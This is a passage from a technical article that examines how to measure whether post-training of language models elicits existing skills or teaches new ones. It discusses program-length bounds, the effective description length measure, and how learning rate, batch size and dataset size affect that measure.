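With the post-trained models, making programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved the score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues say strong performance is accessible with less than a kilobyte. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it easy to reach. The claim about pretraining has some support from tests on randomly initialized models. The best GSM8K score any program achieved with a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B was 1.1%,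 compared with 67.6% with the pretrained model.

Six gigabytes is almost certainly far too high. It is the size of all 3 billion SmolLM3 weights at 16 bits each, so the winning program must have contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But that copy came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program containing the compressed dataset and the same training recipe could rebuild the same weights from under 4 megabytes. The data programs in the study may have missed this score because they used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, while full fine-tuning used 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

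Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that program lengths are only upper bounds, since no general procedure can find the shortest program. TinyLoRA would be worth trying because its 13 parameters would add only 208 bits to the script.

The fall in program length after post-training is also hard to interpret. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of what the programs had to supply before was now in the weights. SmolLM3 also went through a middle phase of training on 3.2 trillion tokens between the two versions. A short program for the finished model shows that the model can nearly do the task, but not which phase of training gave it the skill. To help separate these effects, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

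### Learning rates, batches and thresholds

EDL depends on how the researcher trains the model. Suppose the loss starts at 1 bit and approaches 0.2 bits, and a well-tuned run covers 63% of the remaining distance every 50 examples. With a learning rate ten times lower, the same progress takes 500 examples. The table gives EDL for a training set of 100 examples, assuming extra passes over the data would eventually bring both runs to a test loss of 0.2 bits.

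| | One pass | Extra passes until test loss is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned learning rate | 24 bits | 35 bits |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 7 bits | 73 bits |

With one pass, the low learning rate makes EDL look small because the model has learned little. With extra passes, it makes EDL look large because each label took nearly as many bits to encode on the first pass as it would have without training. The same low rate can therefore make a skill look elicited or taught, depending on the number of passes. Donoway and colleagues regard EDL's dependence on training as a real property of learning and advise keeping the training method fixed across comparisons. But each model and method still needs its own learning-rate search. For a given final loss, the lowest EDL from that search is the fairest estimate. It is an upper bound on what better training would need, just as the length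 of any program that produces an output is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

Batch size can matter just as much. The model learns nothing from a batch until it has processed all of it, so every label in the first batch takes the full number of bits to encode. If the fast and slow learners in the earlier example had received all eight labels in one batch, each would have needed 8 bits. With the same final test loss, both would have had an EDL of 6.8 bits. A researcher who wants to detect a skill that one example can unlock has to start with very small batches.

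EDL is also noisy on small datasets. Its random error per example shrinks only with the square root of the dataset size, so the estimates are least certain at the sizes where a rising curve would differ from a falling one. Repeating the run with other samples and orderings gives a rough estimate of the error. The definition of EDL covers only supervised training, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement-learning results for rank-1 adapters or TinyLoRA.

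Neither measure has a natural boundary between elicitation and teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length that counts as superficial, and their results show why. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with 4,358 bits and 78.4% with about 1.2 million. A cutoff of 10,000 bits would imply that the model already had the ability to score 72% but not 78%, although the extra six points may come from applying the same skill more reliably. EDL has the same difficulty, since a number of bits counts as small only relative to what a similar model without the skill would need.
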